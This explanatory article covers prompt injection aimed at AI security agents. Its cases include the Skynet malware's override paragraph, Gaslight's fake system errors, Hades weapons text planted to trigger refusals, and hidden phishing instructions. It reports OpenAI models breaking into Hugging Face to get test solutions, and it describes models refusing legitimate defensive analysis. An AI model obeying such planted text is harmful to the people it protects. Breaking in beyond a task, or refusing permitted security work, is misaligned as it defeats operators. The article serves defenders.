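# Adversarial persuasion between opposing AI agents in security operations

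## What happens when opposing AI agents read each other's text?

Adversarial persuasion between AI agents is an attempt by one side in a computer break-in to steer the other side's AI through text it will read as it works. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading material, using a tool such as a shell, browser or ticket system, then reading the result and continuing. Attackers use agents to look for ways into a network, and defenders use them to sort alerts and analyze suspicious files. The defender's agent reads malware and log lines that the attacker wrote, and the attacker's agent reads server replies and files that the defender wrote or could have altered. Either side can therefore write this text to influence the agent it expects to read it.

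### Where agents work in a security team

Large organisations usually run a security operations centre, a team that watches the organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Detection software sends the team alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) puts the number at tens of thousands a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises. In triage, the first sorting of these alerts, an analyst either closes each one or escalates it to a colleague for deeper study. A needless escalation takes up some of the colleague's time, but a wrongly closed alert may never be looked at again, and the intrusion behind it continues.

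*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide shortage of security staff at close to four million people, which helps explain why vendors have handed triage to agents. Microsoft offers one, still partly in preview, that starts automatically when an alert arrives. It resolves alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies the threat as real. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that Google's counterpart has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute manual analysis to one minute.

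Agents also analyse malware. Microsoft's *Project Ire* takes a file with no prior labels, works out what the program does from its machine code, and classifies it as malicious or benign. In early tests on Windows drivers, 98% of the files it called malicious were malicious, and it caught 83% of the malicious files. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a later trial in which Project Ire gave a detailed account of a backdoor that most leading security products did not yet flag.

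The monitoring company Datadog uses a language model to check every pull request (a proposed change to a code base) for malicious intent. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. Datadog has since extended the method to whole software packages. Human investigators can take weeks to reconstruct an incident, which means working out what an intruder did and in what order. *Autonomous timeline analysis and threat hunting*, a 2025 conference talk, presented a Google agent that does this across hundreds of millions of log records.

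In one experiment, most of the AI agents leaned towards judging security alerts harmless, even though no one had tried to mislead them. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a real attack sequence. These designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, while the researchers' own design, in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision, missed 3.1%. When an agent's searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five common designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, apparently treating the lack of results as a reason to close the case. Nearly all the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a web server, so the figures are weak evidence of how the agents would handle the later stages of a break-in.

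### One stream of text

A language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the log file under study and the model's own earlier reasoning, with labels marking where each part came from. When a defender agent (an AI agent that protects a system) receives a log file, the label identifies it as tool output, which the model has been trained to treat as information and never as orders. But the label is also made of tokens, and only this training leads the model to follow it, because nothing in the model's design enforces it.

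An agent that reads its opponent's text is exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

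*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how role labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% when the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as the user's words, so the result depended on how the text was written and hardly at all on its label.

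That case study covers one conversation and one open model, though a comparison across more models gave results in the same direction. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with confusion about the source of the text, from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security engineers have faced a similar problem with SQL, a language for querying databases. Many websites once built their queries by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor could type SQL into a form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries solved this by having the application set the command's structure first and send the input separately, so the database can never run the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*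 (2026) treats prompt injection as the newest member of this family of vulnerabilities, in which one channel carries both control and data.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that the comparison is dangerous because of what engineers will infer from it. A database engine executes instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, so a defence can enforce a distinction that already exists. In a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so training it to rank instructions above data, or marking the data as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

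He prefers to start from the "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he says a language model is "inherently confusable". He therefore thinks designers should limit what a confused model can do, and perhaps not use one if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treats prompt injection as related to SQL injection, but reaches the same conclusion as David C, that a parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a grammar, which natural language lacks. The sources therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The analogy does harm when it leads an engineer to wait for a parameterised prompt, which nobody knows how to build.

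Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot. Part of the proof is easy to state. Suppose an ideal observer looks at a model's internal representation of some text and guesses whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

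P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if trusted and untrusted text never produce the same representation and 0 if the two are indistinguishable. Any overlap pushes the error above zero. For single words the overlap is certain, because a common word gets the same initial representation whoever wrote it.

But a model acts on words in context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for those words rather than derive it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make this assumption reasonable. Even if it holds, the theorem shows only that perfection cannot be guaranteed. It gives no estimate of how often attacks work, and it does not apply to systems that decide permissions outside the model, which is where most design remedies begin.

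### Evidence that the other side wrote

A defender agent has to read what the attacker wrote, because that text is part of what it is investigating. If its operator strips out all of that text, most of the evidence goes too. This makes much of the usual advice on prompt injection hard to apply, since it presumes that an agent has some choice about what it reads. A shopping agent, for example, can avoid a hostile page, and at worst its user pays a little more elsewhere.

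*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) examines this problem in logs. A web server records the address a visitor requested, the name the visitor's software supplied and the usernames the visitor tried. An intruder chooses all of these. The intruder also needs no extra step to deliver text to the log, since the server logs the traffic by design. A single request can carry both the attempted break-in and a comment about it addressed to whatever model reads the log.

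They tested the idea on synthetic logs with gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, and gave it no tools. Averaged over four styles of hostile text and three tasks, the text had its intended effect in 26.6% of cases when the model had no protection and in 11.8% under the strongest of three simple defences. The text affected summaries more than labels. In one summarising condition, the model never called a malicious log benign, yet 96% of its summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A supervisor who checked only for the word "benign" would have missed all of these. Newer models may do much better, but the intruder still writes the log, whichever model reads it.

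An attacker agent, an AI agent that tries to break into a system, is in much the same position. It has to learn about an unfamiliar network from directory listings, configuration files and server replies, all of which come from the defender's machines. Unlike the defender, the attacker's operator can give up and pick another target.

### Four aims

Text written for the opposing agent can serve four aims.

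- **Change the verdict.** The text leads the agent to a false conclusion about the thing it is examining. The agent completes its work in the normal way and reports the conclusion as its own.
- **Trigger an action.** The text gets the agent to use one of its tools against its operator's wishes, for example to run a command or send out a file. The agent may describe the hostile material quite accurately and still do the damage.
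- **Stop the analysis.** The text makes the agent break off before it reaches any conclusion, for instance because the model declines to continue. The writer gains from the missing answer and does not need the agent to believe anything false.
- **Waste effort or divert it.** The text keeps the agent busy on the wrong thing, or on the right thing for far too long. The loss comes in time, money and attention, and the agent may never get to what mattered.

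Either side can pursue each of these goals. An attacker wants malware to pass for a harmless utility, and a defender wants a worthless decoy server to pass for the payroll database. An attacker may hope that a defender's agent will run a planted command or hand over a password, while a defender may hope that an attacker's agent will try a planted password, which raises an alarm when anyone uses it. Malware can contain material meant to make an analyst's model refuse to examine it, and a file on a server can contain material meant to make an intruder's model refuse to continue the break-in. Both sides can also plant false leads to use up the opposing agent's tokens and time.

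Stopping the opposing agent helps a defender more reliably than an attacker. A defender who stops an attacker's agent has stopped the attack for the moment, while an attacker who stops a defender's agent gains only if nobody notices the missing answer or the surrounding software treats the lack of an answer as permission. Models do decline legitimate security work, as OpenAI's offer to give defenders access to models with "fewer unnecessary refusals" suggests, but this is not evidence that hostile text causes the refusals.

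A single operation can also combine different aims. Willison (2026) recounts a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent hid text in a bug report to make coding agents run something, and left a forged message to convince the next agent that the change already had approval.

### A suspicious package, from download to action

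Suppose a company lets its programmers use free software packages from a public registry but has a model inspect each new one. One new package is malicious, and its author expects a model to read it. The harness (the software that feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and records its answers) moves the package through four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Where the attacker's text is |
|---|---|---|
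| Download | The harness fetches the package and computes a fingerprint of it | In the file names, code, comments and description, which no model has read yet |
| Model | The model receives the company's instructions and then the package's files | In the same stream as the instructions |
| Verdict | The model answers harmless, suspicious or malicious and gives a reason | Possibly in the reason, if the model repeats it |
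| Action | Ordinary software releases the package, holds it for a person or blocks it | Nowhere, since this software looks only at the verdict |

If an attempt to change the verdict succeeds, the third stage reports "harmless" instead of "malicious", and the last stage, working as intended, releases the package. An attempt to trigger an action can do harm only if the model has tools to misuse. That harm happens earlier, while the model is still reading, so blocking the package afterwards does not undo it. If the text stops the analysis, the harness receives no verdict, and the outcome depends on its rule for missing verdicts. A harness that releases packages after a timeout gives the attacker the same result as a false "harmless". An attempt to divert effort might make the model use up its allowance on a long, dull file and never open the dangerous one, or it might delay other packages waiting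 for analysis.

Real pipelines work much like this. OpenClaw, an AI agent that users extend with downloadable "skills", sends every skill in its marketplace to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The marketplace fingerprints the package and looks for an earlier verdict. If it finds none, a language model reads the whole package. Skills judged benign are approved automatically, suspicious ones get a warning label, and malicious ones are blocked immediately. VirusTotal (2026) describes the model's task as summarising what a skill actually does, whatever its author claims.

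Scanning skills is difficult because a skill can consist largely of plain-language instructions to an agent, which the scanning model must read without following. The marketplace looks up stored verdicts by fingerprint, so one wrong "benign" verdict can apply to every later identical copy. OpenClaw warns users that a clean scan does not make a skill safe.

In this marketplace, as in Microsoft's triage agent, "harmless" is the verdict that can close a case without a person reviewing it. Ramsey and Chakravarty write that analysts keep control of critical, high-impact actions in Google's system, while the triage agent helps automate closing alerts. But closing an alert about a real intrusion would surely be high-impact too. A team with a few spare hours to check its agent's work would probably learn more from a sample of the alerts the agent closed than from the ones it escalated, which someone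 would read anyway.

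## What have malware authors written for AI analysts to read?

In early June 2025 an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded an unfinished piece of Windows malware to VirusTotal. Its author had named it Skynet and included a short English paragraph addressed to any AI model that might analyse the file. *AI Evasion*, a post by Check Point, the security company that discovered the sample, calls it the first documented case of malware that carries such text to evade AI detection. Security companies have since found similar text in a backdoor, a software package and many phishing emails, but very little evidence that any of it worked.

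### Skynet

In Skynet's paragraph, the author orders the model to forget its earlier instructions, behave like a calculator, and confirm that it has understood by replying that it detected no malware. A crude harness that searched the model's reply for those words would record the acknowledgement as a verdict.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes tests on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the injected instructions and kept analysing the code. BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques*, a reprint of Check Point's account, adds that the model flagged the file as malicious and pointed out the attempted injection. One reported test of each model is weak evidence, and both models are now old.

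Skynet would have posed little threat even if its paragraph addressed to AI analysts had been more persuasive. It looks for signs that it is running on a virtual machine, as malware analysts' test computers often are. It then tries to read the user's login keys, but prints them on the same machine instead of sending them to anyone. Check Point Research only speculated about whether the author was serious. The sample shows that by mid-2025 a malware author had thought of trying to persuade AI analysts, but nothing suggests that anyone used the sample against a victim.

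### Gaslight's false alarms

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a far more capable program, a backdoor for Macs that lets an operator run commands on the victim's machine. It can also collect browser data, command histories and a copy of the file where macOS keeps saved passwords, and send them out through Telegram.

SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. Much of the case is based on Apple's built-in malware scanner, which detects the file under a family of signatures that SentinelLABS associates with North Korean operations, and a related sample under another such family.

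The program contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of text with 38 fabricated "system" messages. The author formatted the block to resemble the markers that an analysis harness puts around a sample, so that a model might mistake the messages for the harness's own. Some are reports that an access token has expired, memory or disk space has run out, or operations keep failing. Others are warnings about security flaws. SentinelLABS thinks the author wanted an AI agent to abort its analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue. Text in two other malware families, Hades and Shai-Hulud, seems to have had a similar purpose.

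Skynet contains an instruction to the model, and a model that has learned to ignore instructions in files has a fair chance of recognising it. Gaslight's messages are mostly statements that report problems with the model's own working session. The model's only information about that session is the text it receives, and the harness reports real tool failures as text too. A sensible agent responds to a real failure by stopping or trying something smaller. An agent that mistakes a planted message for a real one will do the same, without following any planted instruction. This is the confusion about sources that Ye and colleagues measured, but here it concerns the agent's own session. The harness is better placed than the model to catch a false report, since ordinary software can check whether the disk is full.

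SentinelLABS examined the file without running it and inferred the purpose of the messages from their content and layout. It reports no test of the messages on any model. The sample lacks the settings that its operator would supply at run time, so it reveals little about who the targets were.

OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the malware causes triage agents to misread or abandon their analysis, which enables data theft. That is the effect the malware's developers intended, but nothing SentinelLABS published supports the claim that it happened.

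Someone uploaded Gaslight to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later the conventional scanning engines there still did not detect it. The fake messages may not be the reason, because those engines mostly compare files with known patterns and could easily have missed a new program with or without the messages. By 30 June, according to Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 security vendors were flagging the file.

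### Has anyone tested the idea?

No published experiment appears to have tested Gaslight's own messages on a working triage tool. The closest is *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which cites Gaslight as a motivation but uses synthetic programs. Each program had two versions that behaved alike, one clean and one with text planted for the model to read. In the main test, two models read the output of analysis tools for 20 programs and proposed what to do next. They proposed the unsafe action that the planted text was designed to elicit in 35 of 40 cases, and never proposed it for the clean versions. When the harness explicitly presented everything from the file as data, they still proposed it in 15 of 40 cases.

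These high rates make it plausible that text in a file could derail an AI analyst. However, they measure how often an agent proposes a planted action, not how often it gives up, which is apparently what Gaslight's author wanted.

Santos-Grueiro also shows that a file can mislead analysts without any fake messages. Analysts often examine a program with several tools, which may all display the same text from the file. The tools then seem to agree, although they are all repeating one statement by the malware's author. In 32 test cases of this kind, a checking rule that counted supporting records accepted the false claim every time. A rule that first grouped the records by origin accepted none of the false claims, and both rules accepted all 32 true claims used for comparison.

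*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared orders with false accounts of what the program was. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, orders changed none of 35 "malicious" verdicts to "benign", while a false account changed 30. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, kept the right verdict more often, but even then they often rated the threat as less severe or expressed less confidence.

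Orders changed no verdicts in that test on Gemini, while planted text changed proposed actions in most of Santos-Grueiro's unprotected cases. The results may differ only because the two studies used different programs and texts. They may also differ because a model judging a file can weigh an order against all the file's suspicious features, while a model choosing its next step may have nothing that contradicts a plausible suggestion. Neither study tested this second explanation. If it is right, a tool that ignores orders when it gives verdicts may still follow them when it plans its investigation.

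### Text in software packages

The package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 on npm, a public registry of shared JavaScript code, posed as an add-on to a popular code-checking tool. When a programmer installed it, it collected the settings stored in the computer's environment, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. Koi Security's *Two years, 17K downloads* describes an unused line in version 1.2.1 in which the package's author assures the reader that the code is legitimate and already tested.

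Koi Security says it does not know whether the line ever fooled a security tool, but Koi's own scanner flagged the package because of that line. Koi does not say when the line was added, so it may be older or newer than Skynet's paragraph.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package was first uploaded in February 2024 and had been downloaded 18,988 times by December 2025, when it was still available. The package could have lasted this long without its message fooling any AI scanner. An open-source security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm left the package up. Vulnerability databases then listed that version but not the later ones.

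In *Adversarial deception*, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested AI code reviewers on malicious code containing misleading comments. File size affected detection more than the comments did. For files over 3 megabytes, detection fell to between 12% and 18% whatever the comments said, because a few harmful lines are hard to find in a large amount of harmless library code, and some files are too long for the model to read in full.

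### Text in phishing emails

Email has produced the most cases. In August 2025, a phishing message warned Gmail users that their password was about to expire. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes possible hidden instructions for AI analysis tools in the message. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* credits the finding to an analyst named Anurag. Neither article reports that a filter let the message through because of the instructions.

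A fake Booking.com invoice followed on 6 September. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* relays an analysis by the email-security firm StrongestLayer, which found that the sender had hidden in the message a ready-made assessment that it was a routine, low-risk invoice and an instruction to classify it as benign. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022 and downloaded a file containing more text of the same kind. There is no reported outcome here either.

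By the spring of 2026, the most common form was harmless filler hidden in emails. Bertiger and Wescott, in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, write that explicit orders of the kind that make headlines account for less than 1% of the cases seen by their email-security company, Sublime. One fake notice about cloud storage contained text from a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size letters, and a fake healthcare announcement contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The senders presumably hoped that a model would average the harmless text with the harmful and let the message pass.

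Sublime's system caught both messages. Bertiger and Wescott call the technique indirect prompt injection, but that stretches the term, because the filler contains no instructions for a model to follow. Spammers padded messages with innocent words to confuse statistical filters long before they had language models to target. A count of "prompt injections" in email that includes filler will therefore be far higher than one that requires an instruction, and the two should not be compared directly.

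In June 2026 the company published a case closer to Gaslight. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a password-stealing campaign whose emails carried text in tiny grey letters below a long blank space. The text imitates the background information a browser might supply to an AI assistant, and part of it is in the first person, as though written by the assistant. Sublime's analyst agent flagged the emails as malicious, partly because of the hidden text.

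In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott said of the filler technique, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation in which it would. A company that sells email filters sees the messages its filter catches, but learns of one that slips through only if a customer or another check notices it. The public cases therefore lean towards failed attacks. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the experimenters know which messages are malicious. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes such tests on AI phishing detectors and concludes that hidden text could still mislead them, even with GPT-5 as the model. A combined defence, which included checks on the model's answers, substantially lowered the success rate.

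### Text in logs

The public examples of text planted in logs for AI analysts are demonstrations. The security company LevelBlue planted text in a web server's log for an AI agent to summarise, and describes its examples as proofs of concept. Pandey and Bhujang's experiments with synthetic logs are also demonstrations.

Eye Security found that the AI agent OpenClaw stored text from outside requests word for word in its own logs, which it may read later when troubleshooting. Anyone who could reach a copy of OpenClaw over the internet could therefore have planted text for the agent to read. In Eye Security's published example, from a controlled test, OpenClaw detected the planted text and raised an alert. Its maintainers fixed the flaw before publication. A project presented at the AI Village, a group that meets at the DEF CON hacking conference, examines which log fields carry an outsider's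 text unchanged through a commercial monitoring system to the AI agents that read it.

The lack of real cases in logs is weak evidence that intruders don't plant text for AI analysts there. Researchers can search shared collections of malware samples and phishing emails, but companies keep their logs private.

### How common is it?

The most often quoted figure comes from web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed 15,387 instances of text written to instruct an AI. About 3,300 of these came from targeted searches of two other databases. The crawl itself found the other 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

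Most of this text is unrelated to break-ins. Website operators had put about 80% of the crawl's instances on their own sites, often to keep AI crawlers from using their content or to detect bots. The search could find only text that used a listed phrase, and it would have missed a newsletter hidden in an email or a fake error message like Gaslight's. Khodayari and colleagues tested a selection of the texts on 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, when smaller models read plain text, and it fell to about 1% or less when models received the page with its structure intact.

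Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, and approached 1% of everything the company observed in May. Detections of short ones hardly changed. The company reasons that hostile text hidden in documents or web pages tends to arrive in long prompts, and considers the rise consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming an operational threat.

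The count covers prompts that the company's own detector flagged in the AI systems it monitors. It does not include malware samples or show whether any model followed the instructions in the prompts. Prompt length is also an indirect sign of where the text came from. Check Point Research notes that prompts have grown longer as companies adopt agents that read whole documents, which gives its detector more text to flag, correctly or not. The trend also covers only three months. None of these sources gives the share of new malware samples that contain text for an AI analyst, which is the number a security team would most want.

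Microsoft (2026) shows that counting emails with hidden characters can be a misleading way to measure hidden instructions. Its researchers searched for emails containing a set of invisible characters that can hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to a model. An early version of the search also matched harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same characters. The improved version matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The researchers checked a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The senders were advertising dubious business loans, and had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that ordinary spam filters would not recognise the words.

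## Why can an AI defender's refusal help the attacker?

A malware scanner can let a malicious package through if it treats a model's refusal as a clean result. Suppose the scanner asks a model to list a package's suspicious behaviour and releases the package if the list is empty. If the model declines to answer, its reply lists no suspicious behaviour, and a carelessly written scanner will treat that as an empty list and release the package.

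Malware authors have tried to cause such refusals by adding text on subjects that models decline to discuss. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) examines one such file for the software-security company JFrog. He thinks a chatbot is usually right not to explain live malware to a stranger. But the same caution does harm in an automated scanner whose designers never planned for a refusal.

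### The model and the filter

A refusal can come from the model or from a separate filter. A model trained to decline some requests writes the refusal itself. A filter is software, often a smaller model called a classifier, that checks the main model's input and output. If either looks unsafe, the filter replaces the answer with a stock notice.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a filter and the model itself each respond to the same request for a working attack on a published software flaw. The filter's notice mentions a possible cybersecurity risk and invites the user to rephrase or apply for special access. When the model itself declines, it explains what it won't write and offers defensive alternatives, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions.

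A model that declines to explain a piece of malware in detail can still warn the harness that the file looks dangerous, but a filter discards the whole answer, whatever the model concluded. Careful instructions probably also help less against a filter. A harness can tell the model to treat everything in the file as evidence, not as a request, but a filter that reacts to the subject of the text may still block the answer.

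### Weapons text in shared packages

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads itself, through the public registries where programmers share packages of code. It steals passwords and access keys and uses some to publish infected versions of more packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* tracks the worm from September 2025. The group behind the early waves released the full source code in May 2026, so Zscaler is less certain who is responsible for the later ones. The report dates the worm's first text aimed at AI scanners to 8 June, in a wave named Hades on PyPI, the main registry for Python code.

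Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes the main malicious file in the Hades packages. The file opens with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program, and the malware follows. The comment contains fake system instructions and text meant to trigger a model's safety rules. According to SC Media, it includes requests for help producing biological and nuclear weapons. Socket, which sells tools for checking software packages, thinks the author wanted to disrupt scanners that feed the beginning of a file to a model. Gaslight's author apparently hoped to do something similar with false error messages.

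StepSecurity, another company in the same business, says instead that the text tells the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. Both companies list the same infected version of a machine-learning package called ensmallen, so they were probably reading the same text. SC Media and Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) both rely on Socket, and Zscaler relies on StepSecurity, so there are only two independent readings of the Hades text.

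The two readings are compatible. Fake instructions might get a "clean" verdict from a model that obeyed them, and the weapons material might make another model refuse. A careless harness would release the package in either case. Cohen's file, from a Shai-Hulud wave that also hit npm, seems to have been meant only to provoke a refusal. Its opening text resembled classified documents about weapon systems, and he stresses that it contained no request for a safe verdict.

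Socket counted 471 infected package versions in the wider campaign, 411 on npm and 60 on PyPI. The count covers several kinds of infected package, and at least one Hades package did not contain the file with the comment, so the total does not measure how many files had text for AI scanners.

None of these companies names a scanner that released a package because of the text. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) warns against treating the weapons material as proof that AI scanners failed. Socket points out that older methods still work on the file, including searching for known patterns and checking what a program does when it runs. Cohen's sample was detectable without a model because its package supposedly held only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it started a program on installation.

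### One file in several setups

Cohen gave the same file to several models in the ways people ordinarily use them: in chatbots, through programming interfaces, inside a coding agent, and on a local machine.

| Setup | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude in its chatbot, through its programming interface, and in the coding agent Claude Code | A filter blocked the answer every time |
| Gemini through its programming interface | A filter blocked the answer |
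| Gemini in its chatbot | The model caught the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and a local copy of Qwen | The models read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malware |

The two Gemini results are the most useful for a security team because they show why it needs to test the exact setup it plans to use. A programmer who tried the file in Gemini's chatbot would have seen it catch the malware, and might then have built a scanner on the API, where the filter blocked the answer.

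Cohen also watched answers being generated before the filter blocked them. The model had begun to point out the suspicious code, and even the planted text, when the filter replaced its unfinished analysis with a refusal, so he concludes that the filter interrupted a detection already under way. He does not report how often this happened, but if it is typical, a more capable model behind the same filter would do no better.

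The test covered only one file, and Cohen doesn't give the number of attempts or the model versions. He expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters. He also doesn't report a run without the planted weapons text, so it's unclear how much of the blocking that text caused. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on its generally available models, so some of the Claude setups might have blocked the file even without the planted text.

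A small experiment suggests that subject matter alone can be enough to stop a model. In *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs*, Dan Q (2026) asked two Claude models to summarise his own blog post about the malware, and the safeguards stopped both. Summarising a blog post is harmless, so the safeguards were presumably reacting to what the post discussed. However, the post discussed both malware and weapons, and he did not test the two topics separately.

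### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models and datasets, lost the help of its chosen models while under attack, although nobody had planted text to cause a refusal. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and its AI triage helped raise the alarm. Staff then wanted models to reconstruct the incident from a log of more than 17,000 events, including which credentials the intruder had touched and which actions were decoys.

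They first tried leading commercial models through APIs. The work required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Fortune (2026), drawing on a later Hugging Face report, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

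Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and had broken in during an internal test of hacking ability, apparently to get the test's solutions. OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber refusals for the test and ran it without the classifiers that normally block high-risk activity. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company attacked by American models had used a Chinese model to defend itself.

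Hugging Face calls this an "asymmetry problem", because no usage policy bound the attacker while guardrails blocked the company's own investigation. At the time, it thought the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model (one tricked into ignoring its restrictions) or an unrestricted downloadable one. In fact, OpenAI had turned its classifiers off. Criminals cannot ask it to do that, so the incident is weaker evidence about them. But they can download GLM 5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. The incident did not test whether that model would help with a break-in as readily as it helped to analyse one.

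The refusals in this case were at least visible, so people switched to another model. The company does not say how much time they lost. Most victims would find the switch harder, since few companies employ people to run large AI models.

### Are the refusals at fault, or the pipelines?

John Scott-Railton, who investigates spyware at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that aggressive refusals create blind spots. Attackers who know which subjects a defender's model will not read about can hide in material on those subjects.

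Models were refusing legitimate security work well before Hades. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made while defending live computer systems in an American college competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement, compared with 11.6% of the others.

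That gap could have arisen because students mentioned permission mainly when asking for riskier things. To check, the researchers rewrote the requests without the claims of permission, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. So the claims probably caused some of the refusals. This is a problem for anyone who builds a defender agent, because its instructions would naturally start by saying that it has permission to analyse threats.

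The models in this study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The models refused none of the requests about log analysis, but Hugging Face was blocked when it tried to use models for that task in 2026. The filters were probably responding more to the working attack commands that filled Hugging Face's log than to the name of the task.

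Campbell and colleagues worry most about agents, because an agent that meets a refusal may fail silently and report the task complete, whereas a person can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. They did not test any agents, but this is the same failure as the scanner's false pass, only in a longer task.

Several security companies reply that the harness is at fault. Zscaler advises that a scanner should escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. Cohen would send such a file to conventional analysis, to a sealed test machine or to a person. He adds that text designed to manipulate a scanner is itself a sign of malice, whatever the scanner concludes.

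Escalating refused packages to a person is the sensible rule, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 new packages are malicious, and that the model refuses to analyse 5 of those and 50 of the harmless ones. About 9% of the refused packages (5 of 55) are then malicious, compared with 0.1% of packages overall. Releasing the refused packages would let through half of the malware, while blocking them all automatically would mostly harm innocent programmers. A person could check 55 packages in reasonable time.

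This reply seems right about Hades. If the harness releases a package only when the model explicitly judges it harmless, a refusal can't let a malicious package through, however easily the model's filter is triggered. The attacker can still cause delay and extra work, but gains much less from that. The reply doesn't solve Hugging Face's problem, because its staff understood the refusals but still needed the analysis, which no rule for handling a missing answer could have supplied.

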